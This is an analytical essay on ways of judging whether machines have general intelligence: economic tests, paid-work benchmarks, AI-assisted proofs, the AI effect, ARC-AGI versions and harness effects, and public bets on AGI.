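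In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could make money. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes giving the machine $100,000 to turn into $1 million by thinking of a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. The machine would also have to negotiate contracts and run advertising with minimal oversight, according to Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*. Suleyman expected a machine to pass within two years. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported that in January 2026 he was still waiting for one to pass and had added the requirement that it make the money legally.

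An agent can make a tenfold return by luck. A fair bet that turns $100,000 into $1 million wins one time in ten. If a developer let twenty agents each take such a gamble, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Suleyman's rules exclude casinos, but a product may also sell because it becomes fashionable by chance, so a success is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how many agents tried. Failure is also weak evidence that an agent lacks intelligence, since most intelligent people couldn't make a million dollars in a few months either. Suleyman says he wants to know what a machine can do, not whether it is "intelligent as such".

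The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge designs several days of work that can be done with a computer, internet access and programs such as Zoom. A machine and a skilled professional both do the work, without knowing the task in advance. They might train as call-centre operators, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

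Of these proposals, Andrew Ng's would give the best evidence of general intelligence. Developers can't prepare a machine for the task because they don't know it in advance, and the training period shows whether the machine can learn a job, which a high benchmark score doesn't. But each trial covers only one job, and a machine that does well in a call centre might fail as a bookkeeper. Judges would have to set several unrelated jobs before a pass was strong evidence of breadth, and Ng doesn't specify how many. He would be glad if every machine failed, because that would deflate exaggerated claims about AGI.

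### Large effects without general intelligence

About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines now do most of what those people did. Measured by Nilsson's fraction on the jobs of 1900, machines scored high before any could hold a conversation, yet nobody infers that a tractor is intelligent. Engineers understood the farm work and built a different machine for each part of it.

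A machine can also replace a worker without having the worker's abilities. In an essay for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis notes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. E-mail replaced much of letter carriers' work, but no e-mail program can find a house or avoid a dog. Davis concludes that measuring human-level abilities may not help predict how useful an AI system will be. For the same reason, a system's usefulness may be poor evidence of whether it has those abilities.

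Economic effects are therefore good evidence of general intelligence only when one system does many kinds of work without being rebuilt for each. Nilsson argued for building systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than pursuing automation with a collection of special-purpose machines.

### Ability without large effects

The mathematician Emmy Noether worked at the University of Erlangen for seven years without pay. When she moved to Göttingen, she at first had to lecture under David Hilbert's name. Her earnings reflected the universities' rules about women, not her ability. A machine's effects can also lag behind its ability if companies don't trust it, laws forbid its use or nobody has worked out what to do with it.

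Electric motors took decades to change factories. According to the economist Paul David, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly twenty years after the first public power stations opened. They took about another twenty years to reach half. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that drove every machine by shafts and belts, and they gained most from electricity only after rebuilding the factories with a motor on each machine.

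The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had exploded, and the effects on the world followed quickly. They argue that AGI would be different:

1. AGI matters because of its presumed effects on the world.
2. Those effects depend on new products, trained workers, reorganised firms and laws, as well as on what the system can do.
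3. These other changes take decades.
4. So when a company releases a system, nobody can tell whether it will transform the economy.
5. So people can meaningfully judge only in retrospect whether it was AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system meets OpenAI's definition. In their view, outperforming people at most work is a state of the world rather than a property of a machine. An AI system can't do the whole job of a medical researcher, for example, unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't and won't. The standard also changes over time, because as machines make some tasks cheap, people switch to others and different tasks come to count as valuable.

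Their conclusion follows if we define AGI by its effects, but not if we define it as a machine with enough breadth and depth of ability. Such a machine already has its abilities on the day of its release, just as Noether was a great mathematician before Göttingen paid her. Hindsight would then give us better evidence that the machine had been AGI all along. Narayanan and Kapoor reject definitions based on behaviour because developers learn to beat the benchmarks without making anything useful. This objection is good against fixed benchmarks but weaker against Andrew Ng's test. They also doubt that anyone can convincingly simulate the messiness of real work, and this applies to Ng's test too.

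Waiting for economic effects also makes it hard to date advances in AI. AI companies replace their models every few months, but other firms take years to reorganise. By the time productivity rises, workers may have used a dozen models, and it will be hard to say which was the first that could have done the job. Developers could help by keeping old models available for testing.

### How much paid work machines can do

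Researchers can avoid the lag by testing machines on real jobs before employers adopt them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video, game design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancers more than eleven hours. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human evaluators compared the agents' work with the freelancers' and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The failures included damaged files, videos that stopped early and poor-quality work.

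OpenAI's GDPval test, also from 2025, gave a very different impression. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work in 44 occupations, and other professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A few months later, OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

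The results differ partly because the researchers divided up the work differently. A GDPval task usually ends in a document or two, such as a care plan or a spreadsheet, while a freelance project may need a drawing, an animation and a voice-over that fit together. If a project has ten independent parts and a machine does each acceptably 70% of the time, it will complete the whole project only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A machine that can do most of the tasks in a job may therefore be unable to do the whole job.

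Both tests used models that are now old. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists newer results that OpenAI itself reported for GPT-6 Astra, such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The tasks in that test differ from the freelance projects, so we can't work out from the score how many of the projects Astra would complete.

Marcus and his co-authors treat modest economic effects as evidence against claims of AGI. They cite a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from AI, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that over ten years AI will raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66%. They also object to defining AGI in economic terms, which is consistent, since a fever can be evidence of flu without being part of its definition. But if adoption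 takes decades, we should expect modest returns at this stage whether or not the machines have general intelligence, so the returns tell us little about whether they do. Acemoglu's figure is also a forecast based on assumptions about how many tasks AI can profitably take over, so it can't be independent evidence that the number is small.

### From writing code to software that people use

Programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so software is a good place to look for AI's effects. A study described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* estimated that AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced programmers used it for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

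Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger effects with newer tools. They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. Their data covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They couldn't assign the tools at random, so they matched each developer who adopted one with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three tools.

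| Output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps across them rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months didn't increase in any of the four marketplaces.

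Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by weak links in production. People still have to review the code and manage the releases, and an agent that writes faster doesn't speed up those steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is the generalised mean that Fourati used, with p = −3:

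output = ((a⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Here a is the amount of code and h is the human effort that goes into the next stage, and both start at 1. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even if AI produced unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%.

A small rise in releases is therefore compatible with very capable tools. A brilliant programmer would also release little if each of her changes had to wait for one overworked reviewer. But the need for review may itself be evidence about ability. Firms check a new employee's work closely at first, then less as she proves reliable. If they still check every change an agent makes after years of using it, they may have found that it makes mistakes they can't accept, though they may also just be following their own rules.

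The unused apps may be bad, or people may not have discovered them yet. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could have improved without appearing in any marketplace.

### Who gets the credit for a discovery

A new scientific result usually has several contributors. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that it can blow up.

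About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of continuous work in total. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes, and other mathematicians had been getting closer to a solution for years.

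Two of those mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had kept drafts on related equations in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or perhaps its agents, knew more about their approach than the company admits. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports OpenAI's reply that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, and that an internal investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Both accounts come from the parties to the dispute. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that the agents can find a new approach, but still good evidence that they can carry out a very long and difficult argument.

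The proof itself is less controversial. By late September, mathematicians generally believed it was correct because the Lean version had passed the computer's check, although several told NPR that the 166-page paper was almost unreadable. Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, so people must still check that the statement is the right one. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blow-up without such a force in November, but hadn't yet released a data file that others need to check it.

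The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled", but the institute considers a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money. In December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said that the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, and that the institute would continue to take its time with the evaluation.

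In November, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and was open about how he and Claude had shared the work. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps in areas where he was not yet an expert, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof a day later. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to give him the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

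We can judge whether Claude is intelligent without dividing the credit for the proof, as a prize committee might have to. If neither Alpöge nor Claude could have found the proof alone, both were indispensable, and no percentage describes Claude's share. We can still ask what abilities Claude needed to make its contribution. Some tools need fairly little ability to contribute. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo describes "AI extenders", such as a phone that shows a driver the best route while she decides where to go. Claude's part in the proof was much more demanding.

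It also matters which system did the work. AGI Society notes that the model behind OpenAI's proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which helped to formalise and verify the result. The discovery is therefore not evidence that Astra could have made it. It also does not show that one agent could have found the proof alone, just as a university's discoveries do not show what one professor could do alone.

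The origin of an idea is especially hard to trace when people share unpublished work with a model. Suppose a group of biologists shares its findings about an enzyme with a model, and the model's developer later announces that the model has discovered how the enzyme works. The model may have learnt part of the answer from the biologists. The developer could help settle this by publishing dated records of what the model received and what it proposed. Outside researchers could also give the same starting data to a model that had never had access to the group's findings, much as Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer.

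## When standards change after a test is passed

Someone who was sure that no machine would ever prove a hard theorem may decide, after one does, that proving theorems never took intelligence. The tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect. If people always reacted this way, evidence of machine intelligence could never accumulate, because each success would stop counting as soon as it happened. But people also have good reasons to change a test after a machine passes it.

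In *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published the same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that once someone has programmed a mental function, people soon stop seeing it as an essential part of real thinking. He credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

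Hofstadter's wording could refer only to the name of a research field. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was talking about the name when he complained, in a 1991 interview quoted in TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*, that an area of AI "ceases to be considered AI" once researchers master it. He compared this to learning how a magic trick works. His example was machine vision, already a $300 million business that few people called AI. The use of a name can change in this way without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Tesler's own wording is more serious because it makes an intelligent machine impossible by definition. It would also mean that translators became less intelligent when a program learned to translate.

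### Santoro and Monin's experiments

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested something close to the AI effect at Stanford, in five studies with 5,111 people. Simmons (2023) describes the design in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes and classed ten as shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces, and ten as distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and being moral. Two hundred people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all twenty, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

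In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a later experiment, just telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect.

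Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but those who had read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as the others did. That is evidence against the AI effect in Tesler's form, which would have led them to rate logic lower. However, participants were rating what is essential to being human, and someone can think love is essential to that while accepting that a machine without it is intelligent. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that they ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such programs every day still react the same way.

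### Justified and evasive revisions

Suppose a swimming club admits anyone who can swim fifty lengths. An unwelcome applicant swims fifty, and the club raises the requirement to sixty. This revision is evasive, because its only purpose is to keep the applicant out. If the club instead finds that the applicant wore flippers and bans them, the revision is justified, because flippers let people pass without the ability the club wanted to test.

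Hofstadter's own change of mind about chess was justified, although it resembles the habit he had described. In 1979, he guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he said he had once thought that chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue could do none of the other things he had predicted such a machine would be able to do.

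To tell which kind of revision a critic is proposing, we can ask whether the critic can explain how a system without the ability could pass the test, and whether they would apply the same reasoning to a person. The critic's motive doesn't settle the question, since someone who dislikes the idea of intelligent machines may still find a real flaw in a test. Monin told Simmons that each advance in AI brings the complaint that it is "just mimicry and pattern matching", although people also learn by imitation. Anyone who dismisses a machine's sonnet because the machine has read thousands of sonnets has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to a poet who has read other poets.

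### Progressive and degenerating programmes

A series of revisions to a standard is easier to judge than a single one. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos faced a similar problem with scientific theories, since scientists rarely drop a theory after one failed prediction. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away what has already happened.

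In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling it, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he had calculated it would be. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both times he protected Newton's theory with an extra assumption, but only the first led to a discovery. The Vulcan assumption just gave Newton's supporters an excuse for the theory's failure to account for Mercury's orbit.

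The sceptics' hard core is the claim that language models imitate intelligence without having it. Their programme was progressive when it led researchers to correctly predict that changing the names and numbers in a school arithmetic problem would cause the models to make more mistakes. It degenerates if sceptics call every new success "recombination" and never say what recombination can't do. Marcus and his co-authors do make some claims that could turn out false, such as their claim in early 2026 that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning. OpenAI's agents then worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and produced a proof, which is strong evidence against that claim for the newest systems, at least when thousands of agents work together.

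Enthusiasts have a hard core too, the claim that these systems are generally intelligent or soon will be, and they often blame failures on a bad prompt or the wrong settings. Such excuses can be progressive. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, when the record grew too long, dropped its oldest part. OpenAI's staff changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. Their excuse would have failed if the score had stayed at 13.3%, but the score on the public games rose to 38.3%, still below the 48% that they estimated for the average human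 tester.

Nobody can check a claim of AGI in this way unless the person making it says what would count as AGI. AGI Society points out that the two executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived named no definition, test or threshold.

### Whether AGI has come to mean less

Marcus and his two co-authors accuse their opponents of lowering the standard. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for many years. Some people then redefined it as good performance on benchmarks, and others as the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. They add that these changes often came as commercial incentives grew.

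OpenAI and Microsoft had money at stake in what counted as AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains that Microsoft would lose its special access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI announced it had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to announce it early and Microsoft a reason to object. In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement.

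The charge is fair when people treat a set of benchmark scores as AGI, because a fixed set of tasks leaves out unfamiliar ones. It is weaker against economic definitions. When the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, he meant systems that could reason with general knowledge and do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Work was therefore part of the idea from the start, and OpenAI's charter sets a high standard by requiring systems to outperform people at most of it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Gubrud now thinks AGI is here. His opinion doesn't settle what the term applies to, but it is awkward for anyone who relies on the original meaning.

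Others have raised the standard. Scientific American observes that after Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a machine was also expected to do PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, which hardly any person can do.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks show how one group of researchers has repeatedly replaced a test as machines caught up. Chollet published the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019 to measure how well a system learns from a few examples. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the benchmarks.

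Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by removing everything except the largest shape. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, however, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%.

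The foundation had a good reason to replace ARC-AGI-1 besides the high scores. In the first competition in 2020, programs that simply searched through huge numbers of possible rules together solved about half of the hidden puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) makes the flaw even clearer. It describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC puzzles and can't do anything else. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single chip, and the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, roughly o3's score.

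ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but often combines several rules, or makes one rule depend on context, so simple search fails. Cognizant's small model scored about 17% on it. The leading models scored below 10% at first, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main advance of the year was the refinement loop, in which a system writes a program for a puzzle, checks it against the examples and keeps improving it. People also guess, check and revise, so using this method is no reason to doubt a pass. The report also notes that four leading AI companies had begun to publish their ARC-AGI scores, which gave them a reason to train for the test.

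*Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the winners of the 2026 competition, reports that they scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the main prize with systems that ran without internet access.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gave the system all the information at once, so they measured what ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best model at launch scored 0.37%.

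A score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't the percentage of games that a model solves. It depends on how many actions the model needs on each level compared with a person:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person takes 10 actions on a level, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model could therefore total 63% by finishing every level with about a quarter more actions than the person, or by matching the person on some levels and never finishing others.

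| Version | Released | What it tests | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Finding a rule from a few examples | 0% (2020) | 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combining several rules | 24% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learning a game without instructions | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

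ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model did well on it, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores belong to one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, this harness preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations.

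With the Standard harness, a model keeps its notes from one turn to the next but forgets its thoughts. Astra took good notes, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the steps it planned. But people who take the test can remember what they were thinking, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, unlike a harness that researchers wrote by hand for one game in an earlier test. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the intended game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

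The Standard harness is fairer for comparing one company's model with another's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement in about two months.

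Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint, that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave a score of 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. Two researchers at Stanford saw changes like this as a sign that the company was rerunning tests to get the highest score. ARC Prize's results suggest that this made little difference here. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all six reasoning levels, with 98.6% at the highest level. With the Standard harness, scores varied much more across the levels, from 17.5% to 62.7%.

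The human standard may also have become easier to meet. The Decoder wrote at launch that models had to match the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's article on Astra uses the median player who finished the level. Such a change can't explain much of the rise. Even if the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, the formula would at most quadruple a model's score for the same moves, raising the best launch score from 0.37% to about 1.5%.

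OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it scores so high that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize agrees that Astra passed the test but doesn't claim that it is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real life is much more open-ended, so the games test only a small part of what humans can learn.

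ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a saturated benchmark would not be proof of AGI. Its disclaimer can still look evasive, because Semafor had reported in April that, according to the foundation, the test would warn when true AGI arrived. But the two statements are compatible, since a smoke alarm can warn of a fire without proving that there is one. ARC Prize does admit it was wrong to expect that people would go on needing fewer actions than machines. With the adapter, Astra used fewer than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Still, people who cited scores below 1% as evidence against general intelligence have to accept 99.9% as some evidence for it. If a machine with general intelligence is less likely to fail a test than one without it, it is also more likely to pass.

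The foundation is already working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition results of 4 December. Faisal describes it as a test of the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. He also reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter and 70.3% without, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%.

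### When nobody can find a counterexample

Chollet has proposed a standard that a machine can't meet by passing any one benchmark. Commenting on o3's score in December 2024, he wrote that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

Replacing a test that a machine has passed isn't evasive if the new test applies the same standard. A sceptic who says the machine lacks real intelligence has to produce a task that ordinary people find easy and the machine fails, and developers can't prepare for that task before anyone has thought of it.

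Failing to find a task that people can do easily and a machine can't doesn't prove that none exists. The strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was. If a machine still failed 3% of all the tasks that are easy for people, a random sample of a hundred would include none of those failures about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). A machine that handles all hundred therefore probably has few gaps left. But test designers don't choose tasks at random. They think of tasks like the ones they already know, so they might all overlook the same weakness.

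Taken literally, the standard is also too strict, since a single odd task could keep a machine from ever meeting it. Dogs easily follow scents that we can't detect, but we still consider our intelligence general. An isolated failure, such as miscounting the letters in a word, shouldn't count for much against a machine either. The standard may be too lenient in another way. Learning a trade over several years isn't easy for anyone, so a machine could do everything that people find easy and still be unable to learn one.

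ARC-AGI-4 will apply Chollet's standard again if ordinary people can do its tasks as readily as they learned the games. If most people can't, because the tasks require a really new idea and few people ever have one, we will be holding machines to a higher standard than we hold one another to.

### Bets and tests stated in advance

A standard is much harder to change unnoticed if it is written down before anyone knows the result. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten tasks. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. He wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

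The bettors expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without inventing anything
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write an engaging short biography or obituary without invented facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two need an expert:

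- write a persuasive legal brief that cites no imaginary cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language

The other four would stretch the most capable people alive:

- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

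The rules address some of the usual disputes in advance. Ten separate systems can't divide the tasks among them, and adapting a system to a task may use no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel acceptable to both sides judges the results. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so Marcus can't easily dismiss them afterwards.

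To reach eight successes, a machine that does the six easier tasks still needs two of the hardest four, which almost nobody could do. Reaching eight would be impressive, but falling short would be weak evidence against general intelligence. Marcus stakes $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, so the bet looks favourable to Brundage only if he thinks the chance of success is above about 91%. Both have promised to give their money to charity whoever wins, and the winner will choose the recipients.

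The judges are not known to have ruled, and the deadline is about a year away. Some recent results are relevant to the tasks but don't settle them. Astra learned unfamiliar games, but simple ones. OpenAI's system translated its own Navier–Stokes proof into a form a computer could check, but the bet requires doing this for twenty out of twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. AGI Society notes that Marcus referred to these ten tasks when he disputed the September claim that AGI had arrived. He was relying on a standard set before the result, as a justified sceptic should.

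Kurzweil made an older bet, in 2002, with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each interview. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the people. This is a hard test, since even a computer exactly as convincing as the people would finish in the top two only about half the time, ignoring ties.

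These rules have already prevented one premature claim. In 2014, newspapers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but he found the program lacking and published a conversation with it to show why. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games don't settle the bet either, since the rules require two hours, and it remains open. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 85% in October 2025.

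If Kurzweil wins their wager, Kapor could pay and still deny that the machine is intelligent. The rules treat a pass as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, but losing wouldn't oblige him to believe that. He would have to explain what the test had failed to measure, though, and everyone could see that he had changed his mind about the test after 2002.

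## How agreement can form without a deciding moment

Turing predicted that language and opinion would change until people spoke of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he didn't predict that a machine would persuade everybody on a particular day. A prediction like this can come true without anyone noticing when, just as nobody knows the day when most people stopped taking the word "computer" to mean a person.

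### Words and educated opinion

Rapaport thinks that the use of words has changed as Turing predicted, but that educated opinion has not. In Turing's day, "a machine that thinks" sounded to many people like a contradiction. One definition of "machine" in a 1958 Webster's dictionary described machines as unintelligent, and Wittgenstein compared saying that a machine thinks with asking whether the number 3 has a colour. No result could change the minds of people who talk this way. Hardly anyone now rules out thinking machines just because they are machines, so evidence can influence the dispute, though this doesn't imply that any machine thinks.

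Rapaport describes two ways people may come to use a word for new things. They may extend its meaning, as they extended "fly" from birds to aeroplanes, which really do travel through the air. Or they may stop caring whether the word is accurate and get into the habit of treating machines as intelligent. People would say the same sentences in either case, so we can't tell which has happened just from what they say.

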